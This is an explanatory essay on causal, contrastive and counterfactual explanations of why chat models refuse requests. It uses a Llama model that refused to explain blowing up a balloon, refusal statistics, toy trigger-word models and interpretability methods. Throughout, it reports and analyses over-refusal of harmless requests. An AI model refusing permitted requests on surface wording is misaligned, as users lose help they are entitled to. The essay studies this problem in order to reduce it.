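# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of why AI models refuse requests

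## What a refusal is, and what "why" asks about it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that continue a text, and they refuse some requests. Developers train them to do so, mainly to prevent them from helping with harmful plans, but the training also makes them refuse requests that would hurt nobody. Users who meet such a refusal want to know why it happened, as do researchers trying to reduce mistaken refusals. They look for the answer in the wording of the request, the model's internal computation, its training data, or the reason the assistant gives. These answers address different questions, though they can seem to compete.

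*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download. Both versions were trained from the same base model on the same harmful requests, but the example replies for the first opened with a stock refusal phrase, while those for the second gave only the reasons against the request. Neither version would explain how to blow up a house. When asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the first apologized, declined to explain "anything that could potentially cause harm or damage", and urged caution when handling balloons. The second called it a fun and easy activity for all ages and gave numbered steps.

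### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply in which the system declines to do all or part of what the user asked. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to whether it is a refusal. The sibling's reply to the house question did not include "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", but it was a refusal because it called the act illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. Other replies announce a refusal and then help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also sorts the reasons refusals state, therefore classifies replies by whether they deliver all of the requested output (full compliance), a recognisable part of it (partial compliance) or none of it (non-compliance). Of 3,200 responses to harmful requests that the survey collected from 16 models, 77% delivered none of the requested output and 4% delivered part of it.

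In a further 2% of cases, the model returned no message because a separate safety filter had blocked the request. Li and colleagues call this "a maximally bare refusal" and exclude it from their analysis. It may look like any other refusal to the user, but the cause may lie wholly in the filter. If so, nothing about the model's own training or computation explains the block.

Replies that give partial help are also hard to classify. Kim and Kim's printed version of the balloon refusal breaks off after "If you want to learn how to blow up a balloon, I recommend". If the missing words describe a method, the reply refuses at the start and helps at the end. Kim and Kim use the term pseudo-compliance for replies that look compliant but partly refuse, deflect, or bury the substance in warnings, and they do not count these as compliance. On 550 replies to harmless questions, an automatic judge using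 their strict standard agreed closely with human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). A judge using a laxer standard, which counted an apology followed by generic suggestions as compliance, reached only 0.48.

Over-refusal, which much of the literature calls false refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. "Where can I shoot a good photo?" is another typical example of such a request. Someone has to judge whether a request is harmless before counting its refusal as an over-refusal, which is easy for the request about balloons.

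### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chat services commonly pick at random, picking more likely tokens more often. This is called sampling, and it means the model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose that after the balloon question, the first token of "I'm sorry" has a probability of 0.7 and the first token of "Blowing up a balloon" has a probability of 0.3. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, it will refuse in about seven out of ten runs.

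Kim and Kim always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the balloon refusal was not a result of random sampling. They also measured how widely each model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, using the entropy $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. On harmless questions that look harmful, the spread was narrower after training with the stock phrase than after training without it. Under random sampling, the model trained with the phrase should therefore vary its opening less.

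Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it turns input text into output scores. There are thousands of them for every token at every layer. They differ from the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Activations depend on both the weights and the text. The two siblings produce different activations for the balloon question because their weights differ, and either sibling produces different activations for the balloon question and the house question because the words differ.

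The tendency to refuse comes mostly from safety tuning, the later training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further on example conversations in which harmful requests meet refusals, or they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights towards replies that human raters prefer. Nobody writes down a rule about explosions or balloons. The weights shift so that refusals become more probable after requests like those in the training set, and the difficulty is in the word "like". Kim and Kim put it as a sum:

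$$\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{sem}}(x) + \phi_{\text{surf}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ is the signal from its meaning and $\phi_{\text{surf}}$ is the signal from its surface wording. They offer this as a way of thinking and do not claim that a network separates the two signals. The balloon question shares most of its wording with the house question but almost none of its intent, so a model that has learned to rely on surface wording will refuse both.

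### "Why this?" and "why this rather than that?"

Whether that last sentence explains the balloon refusal depends on what the questioner had in mind. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton notes that a spark and oxygen are both causes of a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. He thinks this is because many why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when Q is left unsaid. P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative with which the questioner compares it. In his example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Hilton (1991) makes the same point about the atom bomb. If the unspoken contrast to bombing Japan in 1945 is bombing North Korea in 1951, a good answer might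 be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

People do seem to explain in this way without prompting. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, asked ten annotators to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers in any form they liked. In 76% of the cases from one test and 64% from another, the annotators explicitly contrasted the right option with the wrong one. (Both tests set two options side by side, which rather invites it.)

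A contrastive explanation answers a contrastive question. Drawing on the logic of controlled experiments, Lipton requires such an answer to cite a cause that marks a difference between fact and foil. In the simplest cases, this is a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson took steroids, that explains why he rather than Christie won the race only if Christie took none.

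This requirement is stricter than it looks. A rival account by the philosopher David Lewis asks only for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that almost any cause passes this test when the fact and foil concern two separate cases. For example, if we ask why this model rather than its sibling refused the balloon question, "because of its safety tuning" passes Lewis's test, since this model's tuning would not have caused its sibling to refuse. But the sibling went through safety tuning too, so the answer doesn't explain why only one of them refused.

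Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, brought Lipton's requirement into computer science and distinguished two kinds of question. He describes a situation as a pair $(M, u)$, where $M$ is here the model and $u$ its input. The first kind concerns a single situation: why did P happen in $(M, u)$ rather than Q, which did not happen? The second concerns two real situations: why did P happen in $(M, u)$ but Q in $(M', u')$? Miller calls these "counterfactual" and "bi-factual" questions. Since "counterfactual explanation" means something else, "one-case" and "two-case" are safer names here.

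The two-case form applies directly to the siblings, where the question is why one model refused an input that the other answered. Kim and Kim kept the base model, the harmful requests and the training settings constant, so the correct answer is the stock phrase in the example replies. The words "blow up" in the input very probably helped to cause the refusal, but citing them is the wrong answer because the other sibling processed them too.

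We can also keep the model fixed and vary the input. If the model that refused the balloon question answers one about baking bread, we can ask why it refused the first but answered the second. The stock phrase is now the wrong answer, because the same training produced both replies, but the wording "blow up" is a plausible answer. Miller also allows two-case questions about outcomes that are the same when the questioner expected them to differ, such as why the model refused the balloon question just as it refused the house question. Answering this means finding what the two requests share and why changing "house" to "balloon" made so little difference.

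Random sampling adds another foil, which is the answer the same model might give to the same question a minute later. The weights and wording are the same in both cases, so only the random draw can account for the difference. Training still explains why a refusal was so likely, but not why it came on this run rather than the next.

A question about a single case, such as "Why did the model refuse rather than give the steps?", is harder to answer because there is no second reply to inspect. Lipton concedes that his requirement works smoothly only with two actual instances. He suggests that the one-case question is really about what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and that this is usually too vague to answer because an outcome can fail to happen in many ways. An actual foil removes much of the vagueness because it holds fixed whatever the two cases share,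 including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. A contrastive question also presupposes that the foil did not occur, so "Why a refusal rather than partial help?" may have no correct answer for the balloon reply if the recommendation at its end counts as partial help.

An example from Lipton suggests that even a complete explanation of a refusal would not remove the need to choose a foil. A car belches black smoke, and a god gives the owner a full deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. This helps the owner little, because many of the causes in the deduction are also causes of the car's running at all. The owner needs to know why the car smokes rather than running normally. Similarly, under greedy decoding, a language model's weights and input determine its refusal, so in principle one could explain the refusal completely by writing out every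 step of arithmetic. But much of that arithmetic would be computation the model also needs for its ordinary answers.

### Naming a difference and naming a change

A contrastive explanation cites a difference between what happened (the fact) and the alternative being asked about (the foil). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in circumstances that would have changed the outcome. Paranjape and colleagues treat describing a case in which Q would have held as one way of answering "Why P rather than Q?", but the question can also be answered without one. If someone wants a sweeter snack and picks raisins over peanuts, "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" explains the choice without describing an altered case. Miller wrote in 2021 that most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions were counterfactual and did not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil.

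His toy example shows how contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ. A program classifies pictures of small creatures by looking up their features in a table, and returns "Unknown" for any combination not in the table. Bees and flies both have six legs and the same kind of eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The stinger and the four wings therefore explain why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly". The legs are not part of this contrastive explanation because both creatures have six, but they do support a true counterfactual, that the program would not have answered "bee" if the creature had seven legs. The wings are part of the contrastive explanation, but changing them alone would not change the label to "fly". The program labels a two-winged creature with a stinger "Unknown", so both the wings and the stinger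 must change to get "fly".

The two kinds of explanation coincide when changing the cited difference would, by itself, turn the fact into the foil. The siblings nearly meet this condition. If the refusing model were retrained under the same settings with its sibling's example replies in place of its own, the result would in effect be the sibling, which answers. The balloon question and the bread question are a much worse pair, because they differ in topic and in nearly every word that matters, and comparing them is not enough to show which difference would have lifted the refusal. If the refusing model would have answered had the question said "inflate" instead of "blow up", that would be a good counterfactual explanation of its refusal. But it would not explain why the sibling answered, because the sibling's question also said "blow up".

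## Three kinds of causal claim about a refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which he nicknamed seeing, doing and imagining. In rough terms, reading a thousand of the model's refusals and noticing that many contain "blow up" is seeing, and rewording a thousand requests and counting the refusals before and after is doing. Claiming that the model would have answered this question if it had said "inflate" is imagining, because nobody has seen that reply. The rewording test supports this claim better than the reading does, but it measures the effect on requests in general rather than on this one.

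An associative claim holds that something goes together with refusal in observed data. An interventional claim holds that setting something to a new value changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim holds that one particular reply would have been different if something else had been different. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues illustrate these three kinds of claim with medical questions in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021). What does a symptom tell us about a disease? Will my headache go away if I take aspirin? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

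### The three levels applied to refusal

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, and use refusal as their worked example. They write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the outcome ($y=1$ if the model refuses, $y=0$ if it complies), and $h$ for the model's activations at some layer, possibly after a change of coordinates that makes them easier to read.

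At the associative level, the question is whether activations and refusals go together:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

In words, the chance of a refusal among requests that produce the activations $h$ differs from the chance among all requests. To check this, a researcher runs many requests through the model, records $h$ and $y$ for each, and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict $y$ from $h$. If the probe also predicts well on requests outside its training set, the researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer. Joshi and colleagues warn against the stronger conclusions that the model represents refusal at this layer or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both $h$ and the refusal, in which case the probe can predict refusal from information in $h$ that the model never uses.

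This has happened with other properties. A probe could identify each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. But when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT still predicted words almost as well as before.

For an interventional claim, the researcher has to change something. The quantity of interest is

$$p(y \mid do(h := h'))$$

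where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value $h'$ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The researcher compares this refusal rate with the ordinary rate $p(y)$, or with the rate under some other setting. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might produce the same change. Nor does it show that the effect will carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request.

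The same notation covers changes to the prompt, $do(x := x')$, and to the model's weights, $do(\theta := \theta')$. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, also gives interventional evidence. Kim and Kim's comparison of the two siblings does too, because the researchers changed the example replies themselves.

The counterfactual level starts from one run that has already taken place, with prompt $x_0$, activations $h_0$ and outcome $y_0$. The expression

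$$y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)$$

stands for the outcome the model would have produced on that run had its activations been $h'$ instead of $h_0$. Joshi and colleagues pose the question for a prompt on which a model complied with a harmful request, and they look for an $h'$ that would have led to a refusal. For the balloon question we would look for an $h'$ that would have led to an answer. Having found one, we could say that the change would have altered the outcome of this pass through the network. We could not say the same about another question, even another question about balloons, without a separate analysis.

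Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The researcher infers from the observed run the hidden factors that contributed to the outcome, makes the change, and then works out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is whether it would have written "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activations it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Researchers can copy those activations across, a technique called activation patching, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this performs only the second step. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really interventional.

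### Why evidence from one level does not settle the next

The formal argument uses structural causal models. Such a model has a set of observed variables, a set of background variables with a probability distribution over their values, and one function for each observed variable:

$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ and $u_i$ are the observed and background variables, respectively, that directly influence $v_i$. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged. Together, all the functions and the background distribution determine the answer to every question at every level.

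The trouble is that different models can give the same answers at one level and different answers at the next. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, write $M_1 \sim_{\mathcal{L}_i} M_2$ when two models agree on every statement at level $i$. In this notation, the causal hierarchy theorem tells us that, in general,

$$M_1 \sim_{\mathcal{L}_i} M_2 \;\not\Rightarrow\; M_1 \sim_{\mathcal{L}_j} M_2 \quad \text{for } i<j$$

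Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models (all but a set of measure zero), data from a lower level leave questions at a higher level unanswered. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

Evidence at the lower level can even suggest the wrong conclusion. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. The oldest patients do not recover under either treatment. With the example's free parameter set to 0.1, 37.5% of the patients on B recover and none of those on A do, so B looks better. But 40% of all patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone A, against 30% if it gave everyone B. A looks worse because the physicians gave it only to people whom neither treatment would help.

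Experiments close that gap, but they can still leave open what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half the patients on a drug recover, and so do half of those without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half, who would have recovered without it, from recovering. The trial results would be the same either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second. Chen and Du point out that some counterfactual questions stay open even when we know the causal graph, which shows which variables influence which.

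Bareinboim and colleagues note an important exception: anyone who knows the mechanisms themselves can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question. Such knowledge is a distant prospect for most subjects, but a language model is a program. Nobody can go back and withhold the drug from the same patient, but a researcher with the model's weights can rerun the balloon question with one word changed or with different activations at one layer. Under greedy decoding there seem to be no hidden factors left to infer, so the rerun would itself be the counterfactual.

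Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they list as an open question when patching activations amounts to a true counterfactual. Their caution seems excessive for a claim about numbers, such as "had these activations been $h'$, the greedy reply would have been an answer", because researchers can check it by running the program. It is justified for a claim about concepts, such as "had the model not taken the question to be about explosives, it would have answered". To test that claim, researchers have to establish which activations carry the concept and that changing them changes nothing else important. Random sampling adds a further difficulty, because researchers dispute what a counterfactual about a single sampled reply means.

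### A model that refuses on a single word

A toy model makes the levels easier to tell apart. It refuses a request if the request contains a certain trigger word and answers otherwise. The word occurs in 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Let $H=1$ mean that a request is harmful, $W=1$ that it contains the word and $R=1$ that the model refuses. The model's rule is $R=W$, so

$$P(R=1 \mid H=1) = 0.9, \qquad P(R=1 \mid H=0) = 0.1$$

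A researcher who had only a log of requests and replies would see that the model refuses harmful requests nine times as often as harmless ones. It would be natural to conclude that it refuses them because they are harmful. To test this, she could keep the wording fixed and change the intent, so that the same sentence comes from a user with a different purpose. Nothing happens:

$$P(R=1 \mid do(H=1, W=w)) = P(R=1 \mid do(H=0, W=w)) = w$$

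The refusal rate is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, whatever the user intends, so adding or removing the word always flips the reply.

Keeping the wording fixed can change the result of an intervention on intent. Suppose intent affects refusal only through wording, because people with harmful aims use the word more. If we then change what users want and let them write new requests, the refusal rate moves between 0.1 and 0.9. Alternatively, the topic of a conversation might influence both the intent and the word, while intent has no effect on wording. Changing the intent would then do nothing, even if the wording were free to vary. The percentages in the log are consistent with both explanations. An interventional claim about intent is therefore incomplete unless it includes what else the experimenter holds constant.

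We know this model's rule, so we can also answer counterfactual questions about single requests. When the model refuses a harmful request that contains the word, it does what its developers wanted, but it would also have refused the same words from someone with a harmless purpose. "It refused because the request was harmful" is therefore false, even though the request was harmful and the refusal was correct. When the model refuses a harmless request that contains the word, it would have answered had the word been absent.

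If only one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the model refuses 90 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones, so eleven in twelve refusals are over-refusals. The association between harm and refusal is as strong as before, because the model still refuses harmful requests at a rate of 0.9 and harmless ones at a rate of 0.1. These rates come from the way users word their requests, so they don't measure the model's sensitivity to harm.

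Suppose the toy model has two activations. One tracks the word, the other tracks the user's intent perfectly, and the refusal depends only on the first. A probe that reads intent from the second activation will predict refusals with 90% accuracy, and $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ holds for that activation. But when the researcher sets it to another value, the refusals don't change, which makes this a simple case of the BERT finding.

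Kim and Kim add a signal from meaning to a signal from surface wording, and the toy model has only the second. One of their two sibling models refused both the house question and the balloon question, as a toy model triggered by "blow up" would, though many other rules would produce the same two replies. The other sibling refused only one of the questions, so it cannot be a toy model with that trigger.

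To distinguish between such rules, one needs cases where the word appears without the harm or the harm without the word. If every harmful request in the log contained the word and no harmless one did, the toy model and a model that responded to harm would behave identically on the whole log. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so one needs a magnet to tell them apart. For a language model, a request like the balloon question might serve that purpose.

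Removing a suspected cause can also mislead, even when the researcher does it carefully. Suppose a request contains two trigger words, and either is enough for a refusal. If the researcher deletes only one, the model still refuses because of the other. She would conclude from testing the words one at a time that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests on neural networks, which can miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient. Deleting both words together solves the problem in this example, but in a real model the researcher doesn't know in advance which words to group.

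### How often papers claim more than they tested

Joshi and colleagues suspected that papers on the internals of models often describe their results in language from a higher level than their experiments reach. They ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026 and covering interpretability in general, not just refusal. Each claim received two grades from 1 to 3. One grade was for what the method could establish, with probing at 1 and patching or deleting activations at 2. The other was for what the wording asserted. "Correlates with" counted as 1, "mediates" as 2, and "encodes" or "*the* circuit" as 3 (a circuit is a part of the network that carries out some task). The gap between them is

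$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim level} - \text{method level})$$

In 99 of the 185 claims with both grades (53.5%), the wording was too high, by one level in 76 claims and by two levels in 23. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for several claims coming from each paper, is about 44% to 63%. Lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the reason, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere.

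The grading was less reliable than these decimals make it look. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the original grading with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then graded the same claims under fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They had decided beforehand to count a value above 0.6 as substantial. The models reached 0.66 on the methods but 0.56 on the wording, where all seven gave the same grade to 34% of the claims.

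The headline figure also depends on which model rates the claims. DeepSeek V3 judged 34% of claims to be worded above the level of their method, and Mistral Large 66%. Opus 4.5 gave 42% when it used the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5% in its original pass. Joshi and colleagues add that the models were all trained on much the same literature, so even good agreement among them would show consistency, not correctness. Humans adjudicated only about 25 claims.

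A claim's grade can also depend on a single word. The audit's codebook places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers, in the same appendix, places "X encodes Y" at the associative level. If a paper trains a probe and reports that the model encodes sentiment, its claim would be two levels too strong under the codebook but acceptable under the checklist. Hedging didn't change a claim's grade, because graders treated "may encode" like "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues regraded the 12 claims whose gap depended only on a conventional verb or a definite article, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

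They present the audit as a measure of how readers could take the wording, not as evidence that the findings are unreliable, which seems right. The audit makes it plausible that loose causal language is common in the field, but "about half" is a rough figure that could change considerably with a different codebook. A reader who sees that a certain layer "encodes refusal" learns little from the verb, and it is more useful to check whether the researchers changed the activations or only recorded them.

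### Whether it is enough that a method works

A researcher whose method already works may see little point in these distinctions. A probe that reliably flags requests a model is about to refuse by mistake is useful whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe reads. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for a similar attitude. The team reports that it has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and now measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for its ultimate goals. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only when those fail.

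Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without a causal guarantee have had successes. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and probes predict the sentiment of a text accurately. But they argue that such successes may not hold outside the conditions of the test. Some edits to facts in a model's weights have failed when someone paraphrased the question, and probes that did well on one dataset have failed on another.

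They also argue on principle that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if whatever makes the method succeed is also present outside the proxy. To have reason to believe that, the pragmatist must rule out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. This is a causal requirement, so she is relying on the kind of assumption she hoped to avoid.

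The toy model illustrates their concern. Suppose a developer predicts refusals by classifying requests as harmful or harmless, and her predictions are right for 90% of the original requests. Then a pyrotechnics club starts using the model, and half of its harmless requests contain the trigger word. The model has not changed, but it refuses that half, while the developer predicted that it would answer all of them. She would have anticipated these refusals if she had tested the effect of adding and removing the word while keeping the intent the same.

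But the pragmatist can respond that this was a badly chosen proxy task. A test set with plenty of harmless requests containing the word would have exposed the problem without any talk of causal levels. The causal framework also hasn't yet been shown to predict failures. Joshi and colleagues argue that it makes known failures intelligible, and they hope it will show in advance which changes in the data will cause trouble, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this. The theorem shows that lower-level evidence is insufficient, but researchers still have to find out which extra assumption is the right one.

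Still, someone has to choose what goes into the better test set. The developer would only think to collect harmless requests containing the trigger word if she suspected that the model was reacting to the word rather than the harm, and that suspicion is a causal hypothesis. The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound, since an experimenter who tries many changes to the request and measures the refusal rate is already intervening.

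If the researcher wants to reduce over-refusal on requests like those in the test set, the pragmatic objection is strong, and a method that does so needs no further defence until the requests change. If the researcher wants to explain a refusal, predictive success is not enough, because the question was about the cause. Suppose the toy model's users include the trigger word in every harmful request and in no harmless one. The developer's predictions would then always be correct, even though she would be wrong that the model refuses these requests because they are harmful.

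## Which why-questions need which access

Rewording a refused question and retraining the model on different example replies are both interventions, so they provide evidence at the same level of Pearl's hierarchy. A user who rewords the question can learn which words affect whether the current model refuses. A researcher who retrains the model can learn how those words came to have that effect. Whether someone can test a causal claim therefore depends on what they can change, as well as on the claim's level.

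Joshi and colleagues arrange questions about language models in a table by level and by object. The object can be the input $x$, the raw activations $a$, the activations in converted coordinates $h$, or the weights $\theta$. Researchers convert the coordinates in the hope that individual coordinates will correspond to recognisable concepts, and they can then intervene by strengthening one of these coordinates. At the counterfactual level, one can ask whether a given input would have produced a different reply if the weights had encoded different knowledge.

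The table leaves out the training data and the software around the model, and a refusal in a chat product can come from either. With these added, the route from the data to the user's screen has three steps:

$$\theta = T(D, r), \qquad y = f_\theta(s, x), \qquad m = F(s, x, y)$$

The training procedure $T$ turns the data $D$ and some random choices $r$ into weights. The model turns the user's request $x$ and any hidden text $s$ into a reply $y$, computing its activations on the way. Filters $F$ then determine the message $m$ that the user sees, which may or may not be the model's reply. (A filter can also act before the model has written anything, in which case $y$ plays no part.)

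Most users can change only $x$. A developer who builds an app on the model can also change the hidden text and some of the filter settings. For a downloadable model such as Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher with suitable hardware can read and change the activations and weights. Changing the training data requires the data and the ability to retrain the model. Kim and Kim could do this for the last stage of their sibling models' training because they ran that stage themselves.

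Different training can produce the same weights, and different computations can produce the same reply. Someone may therefore be unable to tell how a model was trained from its weights alone, or how it computed a reply from the reply alone.

### What the replies leave open

Imagine two models that refuse every request containing "blow up" and answer everything else. The word-checking model is the earlier toy model with "blow up" as its trigger. The alarm model estimates how dangerous a request is and refuses if the estimate is high, but the estimate is so crude that it is high exactly when the request contains "blow up". Both models refuse the balloon question. The alarm model refuses because its danger estimate is high, while the word-checking model makes no such estimate. No request can reveal which is which, because the two models give the same reply to every request. But if a researcher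 could find the danger estimate and set it to zero, the alarm model would answer the requests it had refused.

An estimate that responds only to two words could be called just a word detector. We could instead compare a model that judges harm well with a twin that reaches the same decisions by looking up every request in a list. But that list would not fit in a real network. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences, and although most of them are nonsense, Llama-3.1-8B has only about eight billion weights. The equivalence argument shows that different computations can produce identical replies, but not that those computations are equally likely in a trained model.

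Real models are rarely exact twins, and rival explanations usually predict different replies to some request. Suppose that a model relying on the wording would refuse 90% of harmless requests containing "blow up", while one relying on the meaning would refuse 10% of them. A researcher sends ten such requests and the model refuses eight. If the replies are independent, this result is far more probable under the wording explanation:

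$$\frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} = 9^6 \approx 530{,}000$$

Even if she had initially thought the meaning explanation a thousand times more likely, she should now favour the wording explanation by about 530 to 1. So requests can provide strong evidence about the mechanism without inspecting the model's internals. But the likelihood ratio between the word-checking model and the alarm model is always 1, however many requests she sends. Often that won't matter, because the two models will also refuse the same requests in future. It would matter if she hoped to reduce over-refusal by turning down the danger estimate, since the word-checking model doesn't have one.

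Access to a model's activations helps, but it does not guarantee a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments in which several circuits reproduced a model's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also scored perfectly on a causal test, in which the experimenter swaps activations between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

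Joshi and colleagues explain mathematically why coordinates can be ambiguous too. An autoencoder is a network that learns new coordinates for its input. Its encoder $e$ converts the activations $a$ into these coordinates, its decoder $d$ converts them back, and training minimises the error

$$\lVert a - d(e(a)) \rVert^2$$

For any invertible function $g$, replacing the encoder with $g^{-1}\circ e$ and the decoder with $d\circ g$ leaves the error the same, because the two changes cancel. In one solution, a coordinate might track danger and another the words "blow up", while in an equally good solution both coordinates mix the two. Researchers often add a penalty that favours sparse solutions, in which few coordinates are active at once, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. Choosing between them requires more varied data or further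 assumptions.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of coordinates, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates.

Some descriptions that look like rivals may also be true together. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a more abstract causal model whose output on the task matches the circuit's to within a set error. By this definition, a circuit can have different interpretations at different levels of detail, so "it detects the words" and "it estimates danger" could both be correct about the alarm model. To make them rival explanations, we need a foil, such as a refusal that would persist if the danger estimate were zero and the words stayed the same. The word-checking model would still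 refuse under those conditions, but the alarm model would not.

### What the weights leave open

Training data affects a model's replies only through the weights. If two datasets produce the same weights, no test on the finished model can show which one the developer used, even with full access to its activations.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this can happen even when the datasets have no examples in common. Their subject is what it takes to remove a person's data from a model after training. Developers usually train a network in small steps, each based on a batch of $b$ examples:

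$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error on an example, its gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The step depends on the batch only through its average gradient. For a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients 1 and 3 has the same effect as one with gradients 0 and 4, since both average 2. If a developer could find a substitute for every batch that contained a certain example, she could present a training history that omitted the example but ended in the same weights.

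Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, the finished castle doesn't show whose brick was used. They conclude that nobody can prove a model never learned from an example by inspecting its weights, and that an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced the weights.

A real model has billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to match the average gradient for all of them. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how closely existing methods achieve this match. In their setting, the developer hands over a log of the weights and the batch at each step, and a verifier recomputes the steps. Even an accurate log will not match perfectly, because computers round their results and can add numbers in a different order on each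 run. But the errors from substitute batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than the errors from these causes, so a verifier could detect the substitution.

Equivalence is more plausible in theory. Thudi and colleagues had proved that a match within any nonzero margin of error is likely if the batches are large enough. Suliman and colleagues accept that infinitely many exact substitutes may exist if the examples can contain arbitrary numbers. But they conjecture that finding one made of valid examples, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

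This result is reassuring for an auditor who has the full log, but an outsider with only the final weights has no intermediate steps to recompute. She also faces a more ordinary problem, which is that two training histories can be rival explanations of a refusal even if they produce different weights. One developer might have used example replies that open with a stock apology, while another might have mislabelled some harmless requests containing "blow up" as harmful, and both models could refuse the balloon question.

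These two models would probably behave differently on other requests, which gives the outsider some evidence. If a model opens its refusals of many unrelated requests with the same stock apology, the replies it was trained on probably did too. Retraining the model without one kind of example would be a much better test.

### Refusals from outside the model

Companies that build products on a chat model can give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. If a toy shop instructs its assistant to discuss only orders and deliveries, the assistant may refuse the balloon question regardless of whether answering it would be dangerous. The user could guess this if the assistant also refused to explain how to bake bread. But only someone who can change the instructions can test whether the assistant would answer the same question under different ones.

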